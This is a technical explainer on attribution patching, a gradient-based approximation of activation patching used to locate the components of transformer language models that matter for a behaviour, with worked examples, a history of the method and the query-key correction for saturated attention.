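# Attribution patching: estimating activation patching effects from gradients

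## Activation patching and why it is expensive

Attribution patching is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour. It approximates an older, exact method called activation patching, in which a researcher replaces one internal value of the network with its value on a different input, runs the rest of the computation, and measures how much the output changes. Activation patching needs a separate run of the network for every part tested. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate all the results at once. Researchers have mostly applied both methods to transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models.

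### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. It first turns each token into a vector, which starts the residual stream at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of this original vector and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads the sum, computes something from it and adds the result back. Because layers only add to the stream, whatever one layer adds remains available to every later layer unless another layer adds its negative.

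Each layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions, and it consists of several heads that work in parallel. At every position $i$ a head computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query at position $i$ with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, and turns the comparisons into attention weights:

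$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $d_h$ is the number of entries in the query vector. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so the weights are positive and sum to one. The head then uses these weights to take a weighted sum of the value vectors, multiplies that sum by an output matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at position $i$.

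The second block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the residual stream's entries and passes it through a nonlinear function. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds the product to the stream. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so neurons far outnumber heads.

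Before each block, modern models normalize what the block reads. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the usual form, layer normalization, as

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)} \odot \gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu(z)$ and $\sigma(z)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of $z$, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift. Because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, a change to one part of the stream rescales all the rest. Models such as Llama 2 skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square instead. After the last layer the model multiplies the final residual stream by an "unembedding" matrix, which yields one number for each vocabulary token, its logit. A softmax over the logits gives the probabilities.

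A component, or node, is any part of this computation whose activation (its value on a given input) a researcher can swap. It may be as large as the whole residual stream at one layer or as small as one MLP neuron, usually at a single token position.

### Gradients and the backward pass

The gradient of a number with respect to some quantities lists how fast that number changes as each quantity changes, with the others held fixed. Software computes it in two passes. The forward pass runs the function and stores every intermediate value. The backward pass starts at the output and works through the same operations in reverse, multiplying by the slope of each and adding the results wherever one value fed into several later ones.

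The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) uses the example $y = \ln x_1 + x_1x_2 - \sin x_2$ at $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 5$. The logarithm contributes 1/2 to the derivative with respect to $x_1$ and the product contributes 5, so $\partial y/\partial x_1 = 5.5$. One backward pass gives both this derivative and $\partial y/\partial x_2 \approx 1.72$, and one pass is enough for any number of inputs. When the output is a single number, computing the full gradient takes less than six times as much computation as evaluating the function, and typically two to three times as much. In *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the method under that name, Nanda puts a transformer's backward pass at about twice the computation of a forward pass.

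Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's weights. The backward pass can also compute the gradient with respect to every activation, which attribution patching uses.

### Swapping one activation

The standard test case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, handles indirect object identification (IOI). An IOI prompt mentions two people, repeats one of them as the giver of something, and stops just before the name of the recipient:

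> When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to

The right continuation is "Mary". GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one on 99.3% of 100,000 such prompts.

Activation patching needs a second prompt that matches the first except in the detail of interest. Nanda uses "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", where the right continuation is "John". The original is the clean prompt, and the matched one is the noise prompt (many papers call it the corrupted prompt). The metric, the single number to read from the output, is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The procedure then runs as follows:

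1. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the metric.
2. Run it on the noise prompt and store the activations.
3. Choose a component, say one head's output at the last token.
4. Run the clean prompt again, but when the computation reaches that component, overwrite its activation with the stored one. Let everything after it recompute, and record the metric.

The patch effect is the metric after the swap minus the metric before. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write it for a component $n$ as

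$$I(n) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(n \leftarrow n(x^{\text{noise}})))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x^{\text{clean}})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\mathcal{L}$ is the metric and "do" marks the forced replacement. If the logit difference were 3.5 on the clean run and 1.2 after the swap, the patch effect would be −2.3. It covers every route from the component to the output, including the routes that pass through later heads and neurons.

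Some patching results can be known without running the experiment. The two prompts are identical until the second mention of a name, and a head at position $i$ uses only positions up to $i$, so activations before that mention are the same on both prompts and swapping them changes nothing. To test the later positions, Nanda copied the clean residual stream into the noise run at one layer and position at a time. In the early layers, only patching the position of the repeated name had an effect. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last token, and patching the positions in between had no effect. Wang and colleagues had already found heads in those layers that pass on information about the repeated name.

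The two matched prompts are both in English, have the same grammar and call for a name, so the parts of the model that handle these features behave alike on both and show little or no effect when patched. The choice of prompt pair therefore affects which parts patching finds. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) looked for the three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output of GPT-2 Small. Patching with the logit difference found only one of the three when they changed just the repeated name, but almost every variant of the method found all three when they instead changed the two names in the opening clause.

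Zhang and Nanda also compared matched prompts with corrupting the input by adding random noise to the vectors of the key tokens. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average attention weight of 0.58 on the right name. Under random noise, their average weights on the two names were 0.26 and 0.21, so the noise had disrupted the mechanism under study as well as removing information. They recommend swapping tokens wherever a suitable match exists.

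*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that an intervention such as activation patching supports a claim about how the edit changes the metric over the prompts tested. Even a clean result doesn't establish that the patched component is the only possible location of the behaviour, or that the finding holds for other prompts.

### Noising and denoising

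The procedure above puts a noise activation into the clean run, which is called noising. The reverse, putting a clean activation into the noise run, is called denoising. The two methods can identify different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) show with two toy circuits in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

Suppose a component C is active only if both A and B are (an AND gate). Noising either A or B breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does not restore it, because B still has its noise value. Suppose instead that C needs only one of the two (an OR gate). Noising A alone has no effect, since B is still intact, while denoising either one restores the behaviour. Noising therefore tests whether a component is necessary when everything else is intact, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient when everything else is noised.

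Evidence of sufficiency also needs careful interpretation. In another of their examples, a head copies the word "Nobel" forward to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer because its clean activation already includes the head's contribution, but denoising the head alone doesn't if "Peace" is still missing. A researcher who ran only the denoising sweep would find the neuron and miss the head.

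OR gates occur in real models. Wang and colleagues found "backup" name mover heads in GPT-2 Small that take over when the regular ones are knocked out. This form of self-repair makes important heads look less important under noising. For this reason, some recent work scores each component in both directions. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for attention heads. The rest of this report uses noising by default, as Kramár and colleagues do.

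### Choosing the metric

The probability of the right token, the obvious metric, is a poor one for finding components because the same contribution from the same head can look trivial or decisive depending on the context. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that this can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point.

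Probability can also hide negative effects because it cannot fall below zero. Wang and colleagues had found two heads in GPT-2 Small that push against the right name. Zhang and Nanda tried to recover both by denoising, counting a head as found if its effect lay more than two standard deviations from the average. They detected both heads with the logit difference, but with probability they missed head 10 of layer 11 (counting from zero). The right name had an average probability of only 0.03 on the noise prompts, so no swap could lower that average by more than 0.03. The threshold for detection was −0.027, and the head's effect was −0.022.

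Log probability removes the floor, but it flattens out once the right token has most of the probability. It also can't distinguish a head that raises Mary relative to John from one that raises every name in the vocabulary. The logit difference separates these cases because an equal boost to both names cancels. It is also nearly linear in the final residual stream, apart from the last normalization, so each component's direct contribution adds to it. When metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most.

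The logit difference can also mislead, because it rises just as much when the wrong answer's logit falls as when the right answer's logit rises. In denoising, a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a recovery, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately.

The choice of metric affects how well a gradient estimate performs. Kramár and colleagues report their main results with the negative log probability of the correct token. They note that the logit difference is linear in the logits, so it might favor a method that assumes linearity. Accuracy figures from different metrics are therefore not strictly comparable.

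### Counting the runs

Activation patching takes a separate forward pass to measure the effect of each component on each prompt pair. This is manageable for a small model and coarse components. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, so patching each one across all positions takes 144 short forward passes. The number grows quickly with finer components and larger models. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 heads, so patching every head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes.

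Neurons are far worse. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 dimensions, according to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), with four times that many neurons in each layer. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens the number of neuron nodes is

$$80 \times 32{,}768 \times 1{,}024 \approx 2.7 \times 10^9$$

which is the figure that Kramár and colleagues give. At a thousand patched runs a second, one prompt pair would take a month. One pair is rarely enough, since a single pair brings its own quirks (Nanda notes that "John" is simply a commoner token than "Mary"), and the average effect over a set of pairs multiplies the bill by the size of the set. For 120 such pairs, the number in one of the small IOI data sets that Kramár and colleagues use, the month becomes ten years.

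Better hardware has not solved the problem. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the amount of computation a full sweep requires as a major challenge of activation patching, and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports the same difficulty for models that turn images and instructions into robot actions.

A researcher can run fewer patches by first patching whole layers, then individual heads within the important layers, then individual positions within the important heads. This often works, but a coarse patch gives only one number for the combined effect of everything it covers. If one head in a layer pushes the output toward the right name and another pushes it away, their effects can largely cancel, and the researcher may never test that layer's heads separately.

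Most runs in an exhaustive sweep also patch components that turn out not to matter. The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues describe has 26 heads and covers 1.1% of the combinations of head and token position. An imprecise estimate would still be useful here if it took little compute and placed that small fraction near the top of the list, where exact patching could check it.

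## How one backward pass estimates every patch

Attribution patching treats a patch as a small step away from the clean run. If the step is small enough, the slope of the metric at the starting point predicts how much the metric changes, so the model doesn't have to run again.

### The formula

Take one component $n$, and let $F_n(v)$ be the metric when a researcher forces $n$ to the value $v$ on the clean prompt and lets the rest of the model recompute. Forcing a component to the value it already has changes nothing, so the patch effect is $F_n(n^{\text{noise}}) - F_n(n^{\text{clean}})$. Write $\delta = n^{\text{noise}} - n^{\text{clean}}$ for the patch difference. A Taylor expansion around the clean activation gives

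$$F_n(n^{\text{clean}} + \delta) = F_n(n^{\text{clean}}) + \delta^\top \nabla F_n(n^{\text{clean}}) + R$$

where $R$ collects the terms of second and higher order in $\delta$. Dropping $R$ leaves the AtP estimate:

$$\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \delta^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n} = \sum_k \delta_k \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n_k}$$

The gradient comes from the clean run, and the sum covers the entries of the activation vector. If a component has three entries, with a patch difference of (0.5, −1, 0) and a gradient of (2, 0.3, 9), the estimate is (0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 0.3) + (0 × 9) = 0.7. The third entry has the largest gradient but contributes nothing because its value is the same on both prompts. As with activation patching, using matched prompts therefore keeps the activations they share from affecting the result.

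### The algorithm

For one prompt pair, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the noise prompt and store the activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, store the activations and compute the metric.
3. Run a backward pass from the metric through the clean run, and store the gradient at every activation.
4. For each component, subtract the clean activation from the noise activation, multiply the result by the gradient entry by entry, and add up the products.

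Exact patching needs a new run for each component because each patch changes the computation that follows it. But the gradients are all computed on the same unpatched clean run, because the Taylor expansion for every component starts there.

A single backward pass produces all of these gradients because it can't reach the early layers without first computing the gradients at the later ones. Suppose an activation $h_1$ determines $h_2$, which determines the metric. By the chain rule,

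$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_1} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_2} \cdot \frac{\partial h_2}{\partial h_1}$$

so the gradient at $h_2$ is an intermediate result on the way to $h_1$. Ordinary training computes these intermediate results as well, on the way to the gradients of the weights. Attribution patching only has to keep them. Like the exact patch effect, the gradient covers every route from the component to the output.

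Attribution patching needs a metric with a nonzero gradient at the clean run. This rules out the KL divergence between the patched model's output and the clean model's. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and never negative, so the clean run is its minimum and every gradient there is zero. Syed, Rager and Conmy point out this problem in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) and use task-specific metrics such as the logit difference instead.

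For denoising, the two prompts swap roles, so the backward pass goes through the noise run and the patch difference changes sign. Nanda presented the method in this direction. Both directions use the same two forward passes, but each needs its own backward pass.

### A worked example

Let the metric be $2a + b^2 + ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are the activations of two components that do not affect each other. On the clean prompt $a = b = 1$, and on the noise prompt $a = 3$ and $b = 1.5$. The clean metric is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4.

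Patching $a$ alone gives 6 + 1 + 3 = 10, an exact effect of 6. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $2 + b = 3$ on the clean run and the patch difference is 2, so the estimate is also 6. Patching $b$ alone gives 2 + 2.25 + 1.5 = 5.75, an exact effect of 1.75. The gradient with respect to $b$ is $2b + a = 3$ and the patch difference is 0.5, so the estimate is 1.5.

| Patch | Exact effect | AtP estimate |
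|---|---|---|
| $a$ alone | 6 | 6 |
| $b$ alone | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| $a$ and $b$ together | 8.75 | 7.5 |

The estimate for $a$ is exact, however large the patch difference, because the metric is linear in $a$ when $b$ is fixed. The estimate for $b$ is 0.25 too small because $b^2$ curves upward, so the slope at $b = 1$ understates how much the metric increases when $b$ rises to 1.5.

Patching both components together has an exact effect of 8.75, but their separate exact effects add up to 7.75. The missing 1 comes from the term $ab$. It is the product of the two patch differences, 2 × 0.5, and appears only when both activations change at once. Exact patching of one component at a time also misses this interaction, so the gradient approximation doesn't cause the gap. The joint estimate of 7.5 misses both the interaction and the curvature.

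Interactions like this occur in the IOI circuit. The name mover heads attend to a name using both a query, with information about which name the prompt repeats, and keys, with information about each name's position. Nanda compares this to a logical AND. When the prompts differ only in which name they repeat, the keys are already right in both, so patching the query alone can have its full effect. With a noise prompt of unrelated text, patching only the query or only the keys would not be enough.

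If a researcher already knows one of the interacting components, Nanda suggests patching it in first and then computing new gradients from that altered run. In the example, setting $a$ to 3 raises the gradient with respect to $b$ from 3 to 5 and the estimate from 1.5 to 2.5. The exact additional effect is 2.75, so the estimate now includes the interaction and misses only the curvature.

The interaction also explains why noising and denoising can give effects of different sizes for the same component, even when both estimates are exact. Noising $a$ from 1 to 3 raised the metric by 6, but restoring it from 3 to 1 in the noise run lowers the metric by 7, because $b$ now has its noise value. The gradient on the noise run is 3.5, so the estimate is $3.5 \times (1 - 3) = -7$, which matches the true effect.

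### Adding up the estimates

An attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, and each head affects the rest of the model only through that sum. The gradient is therefore the same vector $g$ for every head's output in the layer, and the estimate for the whole layer splits exactly into the estimates for its heads:

$$\delta_{\text{layer}}^\top g = \Big(\sum_h \delta_h\Big)^\top g = \sum_h \delta_h^\top g$$

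By the same argument, the estimate for an MLP layer is the sum of the estimates for its neurons, and a component's estimate across all token positions is the sum of its estimates at each position.

A researcher can thus compute the finest-grained estimates once and add them up to get coarser ones. If two heads in a layer have opposite effects, the same three passes give both their separate estimates and the total. Exact patch effects don't generally add up this way. In the example, the separate effects are 6 and 1.75, but the joint effect is 8.75.

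Estimates from different layers do not sum to a meaningful total, because an early component's effect includes what it does through later ones. Suppose a component in layer 7 has activation $x$, a component in layer 8 computes $y = 2x$, and the metric is $y$. If $x$ is 1 on the clean prompt and 2 on the noise prompt, then $y$ goes from 2 to 4. Multiplying each activation's change by its gradient gives an estimate of 1 × 2 = 2 for $x$ and 2 × 1 = 2 for $y$. Both are exact, but their sum of 4 is twice the actual change in the metric, because it counts the same change once at $x$ and again at $y$.

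### Patching a neuron after its nonlinearity

An MLP neuron offers two places to patch: the weighted sum $z$ that enters its nonlinear function $f$, and the output $f(z)$. In exact patching the choice makes no difference, since replacing $z$ with its noise value also gives $f(z)$ its noise value. The two estimates differ:

$$\text{before: } (z^{\text{noise}} - z^{\text{clean}})\, f'(z^{\text{clean}})\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f} \qquad \text{after: } \big(f(z^{\text{noise}}) - f(z^{\text{clean}})\big)\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial f}$$

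The first replaces $f$ with a straight line. The second uses the actual change in the neuron's output, which the two forward passes have already computed, and approximates only the computation after the neuron.

Whether a neuron is patched before or after its nonlinearity can determine whether the method finds it. Suppose the nonlinearity is ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Let the neuron's input $z$ be −1 on the clean prompt and 2 on the noise prompt, and let the metric rise by 0.5 for each unit of the neuron's output. The estimate after the nonlinearity is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The estimate before it is 3 × 0 × 0.5 = 0, because ReLU is flat at −1. Kramár and colleagues patch neurons after the nonlinearity for this reason. Doing so requires no extra computation and makes the metric closer to linear in the patched value.

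### Averaging over prompt pairs

Researchers usually want a component's importance over a set of prompt pairs. Kramár and colleagues define the true contribution as the absolute value of the average patch effect. For the estimate, however, they take absolute values first and then average:

$$\hat{c}_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\big|\hat{I}_{\text{AtP}}(n; x^{\text{clean}}, x^{\text{noise}})\big|\,\right]$$

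Taking absolute values before averaging the estimates across prompt pairs helps because small errors matter more when positive and negative effects partly cancel. Suppose a component's exact effects on two prompt pairs are 2 and −1, an average of 0.5, and the estimates are 1.5 and −1.5. The estimates average to zero, so the component would fall to the bottom of the ranking. The average of their absolute values is 1.5, which keeps it near the top.

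Taking the absolute value before averaging also gives a high score to a component whose exact effects cancel across prompts, so exact patching is needed to rule it out. The score also loses the sign, so it can't separate the heads that push toward the right name from those that push against it. Kramár and colleagues report that effects often cancel across their IOI prompts, but they didn't measure how much taking the absolute value first improves the ranking. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, had earlier called the absolute value crucial in a closely related score because it keeps positive and negative contributions from cancelling.

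### The speed-up

Nanda calculates that a full sweep over heads and positions in GPT-2 XL takes 120,000 forward passes on a 100-token prompt. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, counting the backward pass as two, so it uses about 30,000 times less compute than the sweep. The final multiplications add almost nothing, since their number grows only with the number of stored activation values.

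The advantage grows with the number of components. For the 2.7 billion neuron nodes of Chinchilla on a 1,024-token prompt, the same arithmetic gives a factor of about 670 million. Averaging over more prompt pairs increases the compute for both methods in proportion, so the factor stays the same.

Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since patching from coarse to fine needs far fewer runs than a full sweep. The comparison also leaves out the runs needed to check the results. If a researcher verifies the 1,000 highest-ranked heads and positions in the GPT-2 XL example by exact patching, the total comes to about 1,004 forward passes, nearly all of them for verification. The full sweep still takes about 120 times as many.

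With small changes, the method also works for edges, which are the connections between pairs of components. The estimate for an edge is the change in the earlier component's output times the gradient at the later component's input.

### Where the method came from

Nanda developed attribution patching at the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2022, with Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume. Olah had suggested looking at gradient-based approximations. The write-up came later. Kramár and colleagues cite it as 2022 and Syed and colleagues as 2023. The later year is right, since Nanda's index of posts on the same website, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, dates it to 4 February 2023.

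The formula itself is older. Researchers who wanted to make neural networks smaller or faster had used it to decide which parts to remove. Removing a part means replacing its activation with zero, so the patch difference is minus the activation, and the size of the estimate is

$$\left|\, n^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n} \,\right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is now the loss, the error that training reduces. Figurnov, Ibraimova and colleagues (2015), in *PerforatedCNNs*, used this score to speed up image-recognition networks by skipping the computation at unimportant positions and filling the gaps from neighbouring ones.

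In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) independently arrived at a similar score. They used it to remove whole feature maps, the outputs of single learned filters. The image network VGG-16 has 4,224 of them. An older pruning method, Optimal Brain Damage (1990), ignored the first-order term because training drives the gradient toward zero, so the term averages about zero over the data. It used second derivatives instead. Molchanov and colleagues observed that the term's typical size is still informative. If its values follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, their average absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8\sigma$. In their implementation, computing the Optimal Brain Damage scores took 30 times as long as computing their own.

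Michel and colleagues applied the score to attention heads. By removing the lowest-scoring heads first, they could cut 20% of the heads from a translation model and 40% from the language model BERT without noticeable damage. This order worked better than ranking the heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone. This doesn't show that the gradient score better estimates a single head's effect, because the experiment removed many heads together and neither ranking accounts for interactions between them.

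Others used the same score before Nanda's post. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) applied it to the heads of a 66-billion-parameter model, and *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) used it to extract circuits from vision networks. It is still used for pruning, as in *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025).

Nanda's version takes the replacement activation from a matched prompt instead of setting it to zero, so the score isolates the difference between the two prompts. The pruning score covers everything a component does for the output, which is what matters when deciding whether to delete it. Nanda also tried a variant without a noise prompt, which multiplies each attention weight by its own gradient. It quickly picked out many of the important heads in the IOI task, but it seemed to also pick up connections that only help the model work out that a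 name should come next.

Nanda presents attribution patching as an exploratory tool for generating hypotheses, to be followed by exact patching of the highest-ranked components or by more rigorous tests. One argument for it is that it mostly fails where activation patching also fails. Both methods miss the interaction in the worked example when they patch one component at a time, but exact patching avoids the errors that attribution patching makes because of curvature or a flat region such as ReLU's. A single exact patch corrects such an error if it makes an unimportant component look important. But an important component that looks unimportant may never be checked, so Nanda considers false negatives the more serious problem.

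## Missed effects from saturated attention, and the query-key correction

Attribution patching is especially prone to missing the effects of patching queries and keys. Queries and keys determine a head's attention weights through a softmax, which is almost flat when the head puts nearly all its weight on one position. A small change to a query or key then barely changes the weights, so the gradient and the AtP estimate are both close to zero. But a patch often makes a larger change, which may shift the head's attention to another position.

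Nanda calls a region saturated when the slope there is near zero. Examples include attention weights close to 0 or 1, a neuron whose input is far below zero, and the log probability of a token the model is already confident about.

### Why the gradient vanishes

Let $s_{ij}$ be the attention score, the scaled product of the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$ that enters the softmax. Suppose a patch changes only the key at position $t$. For the query at position $i$, only $s_{it}$ changes, and the exponentials of the other scores add up to a constant. The attention weight on position $t$ is then a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

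$$a_{it} = \frac{e^{s_{it}}}{e^{s_{it}} + \sum_{j \neq t} e^{s_{ij}}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}, \qquad u = s_{it} - \log \sum_{j \neq t} e^{s_{ij}}$$

If the head can attend to only two positions, $u$ is the gap between their scores. The slope of the curve is $a_{it}(1-a_{it})$, which is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 and about 0.0025 when the weight is 0.9975.

If the gap is +6 on the clean prompt and the noise key changes it to −6, the weight falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025, a drop of about 0.995. The linear approximation multiplies the starting slope of 0.0025 by the change of −12 and predicts a drop of 0.03. The estimate is too small by a factor of about 34, however much the metric depends on this attention weight.

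The size of the error depends mainly on where the weight starts:

| Gap | Attention weight | Actual change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 to −6 | 0.998 to 0.002 | −0.995 | −0.030 |
| −0.85 to +0.85 | 0.30 to 0.70 | +0.40 | +0.36 |
| 0 to +6 | 0.50 to 0.998 | +0.498 | +1.5 |

Nanda gives an attention weight moving from 0.3 to 0.7 as an example of a change that attribution patching should handle well, and the error there is about a tenth. When the weight starts at 0.5 and ends near 1, the estimated change is three times the true one. That implies a final weight of 2, although no attention weight can exceed 1.

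An overestimate like this costs less than an underestimate, because verification exposes it.

Denoising doesn't solve the problem when attention is saturated on both prompts. In the example above, the slope at −6 is the same as at +6, so starting from the noise prompt gives an equally poor estimate. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, found a similar pattern for a connection between two components in the IOI task. They moved the activation from its value on one prompt to its value on the other in five steps and computed the gradient along the way. The gradient stayed near zero over the first and last fifths of the path and varied only in between.

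Patching a query changes all of its scores at once, so the one-variable sigmoid no longer describes the result. The gradient still vanishes, because the derivative of each weight with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial a_{ij}}{\partial s_{ik}} = a_{ij}\,(\mathbb{1}[j=k] - a_{ik})$$

where $\mathbb{1}[j=k]$ is 1 if $j$ and $k$ are the same position and 0 otherwise. If one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, every one of these derivatives is close to 0.

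Value vectors don't have this problem, because a head's output is linear in its values when the attention weights are fixed. A value at a position with almost no attention weight has a small gradient, and patching it changes the head's output very little.

### Correcting the estimate for queries

Kramár and colleagues correct the estimate by computing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for what follows. For a query, this takes three steps:

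1. Combine the query from the noise run with the keys from the clean run, and compute the resulting attention weights.
2. Subtract the clean attention weights.
3. Multiply each difference by the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight, and add up the products.

As a formula, the corrected estimate for the query at position $i$ is

$$\hat{I}_{\text{QK}}(q_i) = \sum_{j \le i} \left(a_{ij}^{\text{patch}} - a_{ij}^{\text{clean}}\right) \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_{ij}}$$

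The gradients on the attention weights come from the backward pass that attribution patching already uses.

Suppose a head can attend to two positions, and the metric's gradient is 2 for the weight on position 1 and −1 for the weight on position 2. If the noise query changes position 1's score minus position 2's from +6 to −6, the weight on position 1 falls by about 0.995 and the weight on position 2 rises by the same amount. The corrected estimate is then (−0.995 × 2) + (0.995 × −1) ≈ −2.99, while the uncorrected estimate is −0.09.

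The correction works on the same principle as patching a neuron after its nonlinearity, but it needs some extra computation. It can't reuse the attention weights from the noise run, because those combine noise queries with noise keys, while patching a query leaves the clean keys in place. Computing the right weights for all queries takes about as much compute as attention in an ordinary forward pass.

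### Correcting the estimate for keys

Keys are harder because every query from a key's position onward may attend to it, so a key's estimate has to add up its effects on the attention weights of all those queries. On a prompt of $T$ tokens, the direct method patches each of the $T$ keys in turn and recomputes up to $T$ weights for each of up to $T$ queries, which takes on the order of $T^3$ operations per head. At 1,024 tokens, $T^3$ is about a billion, compared with about a million for $T^2$.

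Kramár and colleagues reduce the cost to order $T^2$ by using the fact that patching one key changes only one score for each query. Call that change $\Delta_{it}$. It is the new score, from the clean query and the noise key, minus the clean score. From the sigmoid formula, the log odds of the weight shift by exactly this amount:

$$\log\frac{a_{it}^{\text{patch}}}{1-a_{it}^{\text{patch}}} = \log\frac{a_{it}}{1-a_{it}} + \Delta_{it}$$

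This gives the new weight on position $t$ without recomputing the softmax. The other weights keep their proportions to one another, since their scores haven't changed. They all grow or shrink by the same factor to keep the total at one, so a single number describes the whole change:

$$\lambda_{it} = \frac{a_{it}^{\text{patch}} - a_{it}}{1-a_{it}}$$

The weight on position $t$ changes by $\lambda_{it}(1-a_{it})$, and every other weight changes by $-\lambda_{it}a_{ij}$. Writing $g_{ij}$ for the gradient of the metric with respect to $a_{ij}$, the contribution of this query to the key's estimate is

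$$\lambda_{it}\,(g_{it} - b_i), \qquad b_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,g_{ij}$$

The average $b_i$ is the same for every key, so the algorithm computes it once per query. Each query-key pair then takes only a few operations, and there are at most $T^2$ pairs. Adding the contributions from all the queries gives the corrected estimate for the key.

For example, suppose a query has weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on three positions, with gradients of 2, −1 and 0. The weighted average gradient $b$ is 1 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.7. If the noise key at the first position lowers its score by 2, the log odds of that position's weight fall from 0 to −2, and the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.119. This gives $\lambda$ = (0.119 − 0.5)/0.5 = −0.762 and a contribution of −0.762 × (2 − 0.7) = −0.99.

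Recomputing all three weights gives the same answer, −0.99. The other two positions share the remaining 0.881 in the ratio 3 to 2, so the weights become 0.119, 0.528 and 0.352, and the changes are then multiplied by the gradients. The uncorrected estimate of −1.3 overestimates the effect because the weight started at one half, where the sigmoid is steepest.

The formula for $\lambda$ divides by $1-a_{it}$, which is tiny in the saturated cases the correction is meant to handle. To avoid numerical errors, the algorithm works with logarithms and computes the log odds of the largest weight directly from the scores.

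The QK fix for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes, because it repeats only parts of the attention computation and doesn't run the MLPs. *AtP* compares the accuracy of the corrected and uncorrected estimates at different budgets.

The correction takes more compute for edges than for whole components. When a researcher patches whole components, each query has only one replacement value per prompt pair. With edges, every earlier component that feeds into the query changes it differently, and each change needs its own softmax calculation. On short prompts, this multiplies the compute for edges into queries and keys by about $(T+1)/2$, or 8 for a 15-token prompt.

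*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) changes the softmax's gradient instead of recomputing its output. It does this by adjusting the temperature, which controls how sharply the softmax favours the highest score.

### False negatives in Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues looked for the problem in Pythia-12B, an openly available 12-billion-parameter model. In their clean prompt, the city is Barcelona and the correct completion is its country, "Spain". In the noise prompt, the city is Beijing and the correct completion is "China". They measured the exact patch effect of every query, key, value and head output at every token position, then plotted each component's true rank against its attribution patching rank.

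Attribution patching ranked many components with large effects far too low, especially queries and keys. To find out why, Kramár and colleagues coloured each query and key by the largest change that patching it caused in any attention weight. Many of the false negatives had large changes, as expected if attention was saturated.

The colours show how far a weight moved but not where it started, so they don't establish on their own that saturation was the cause. The sigmoid's shape supports that explanation, since a large change in weight produces a severe underestimate only if the weight starts near 0 or 1. The QK fix provides more direct evidence because it changes only how the estimate handles the softmax. It removed many of the false negatives and accounted for most of the improvement on this prompt pair, with GradDrop adding less.

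These plots show that saturation occurs in a fairly large model on an ordinary factual question, and that the softmax step caused many of the misses. They cover only one pair of prompts, so they can't show how common saturation is.

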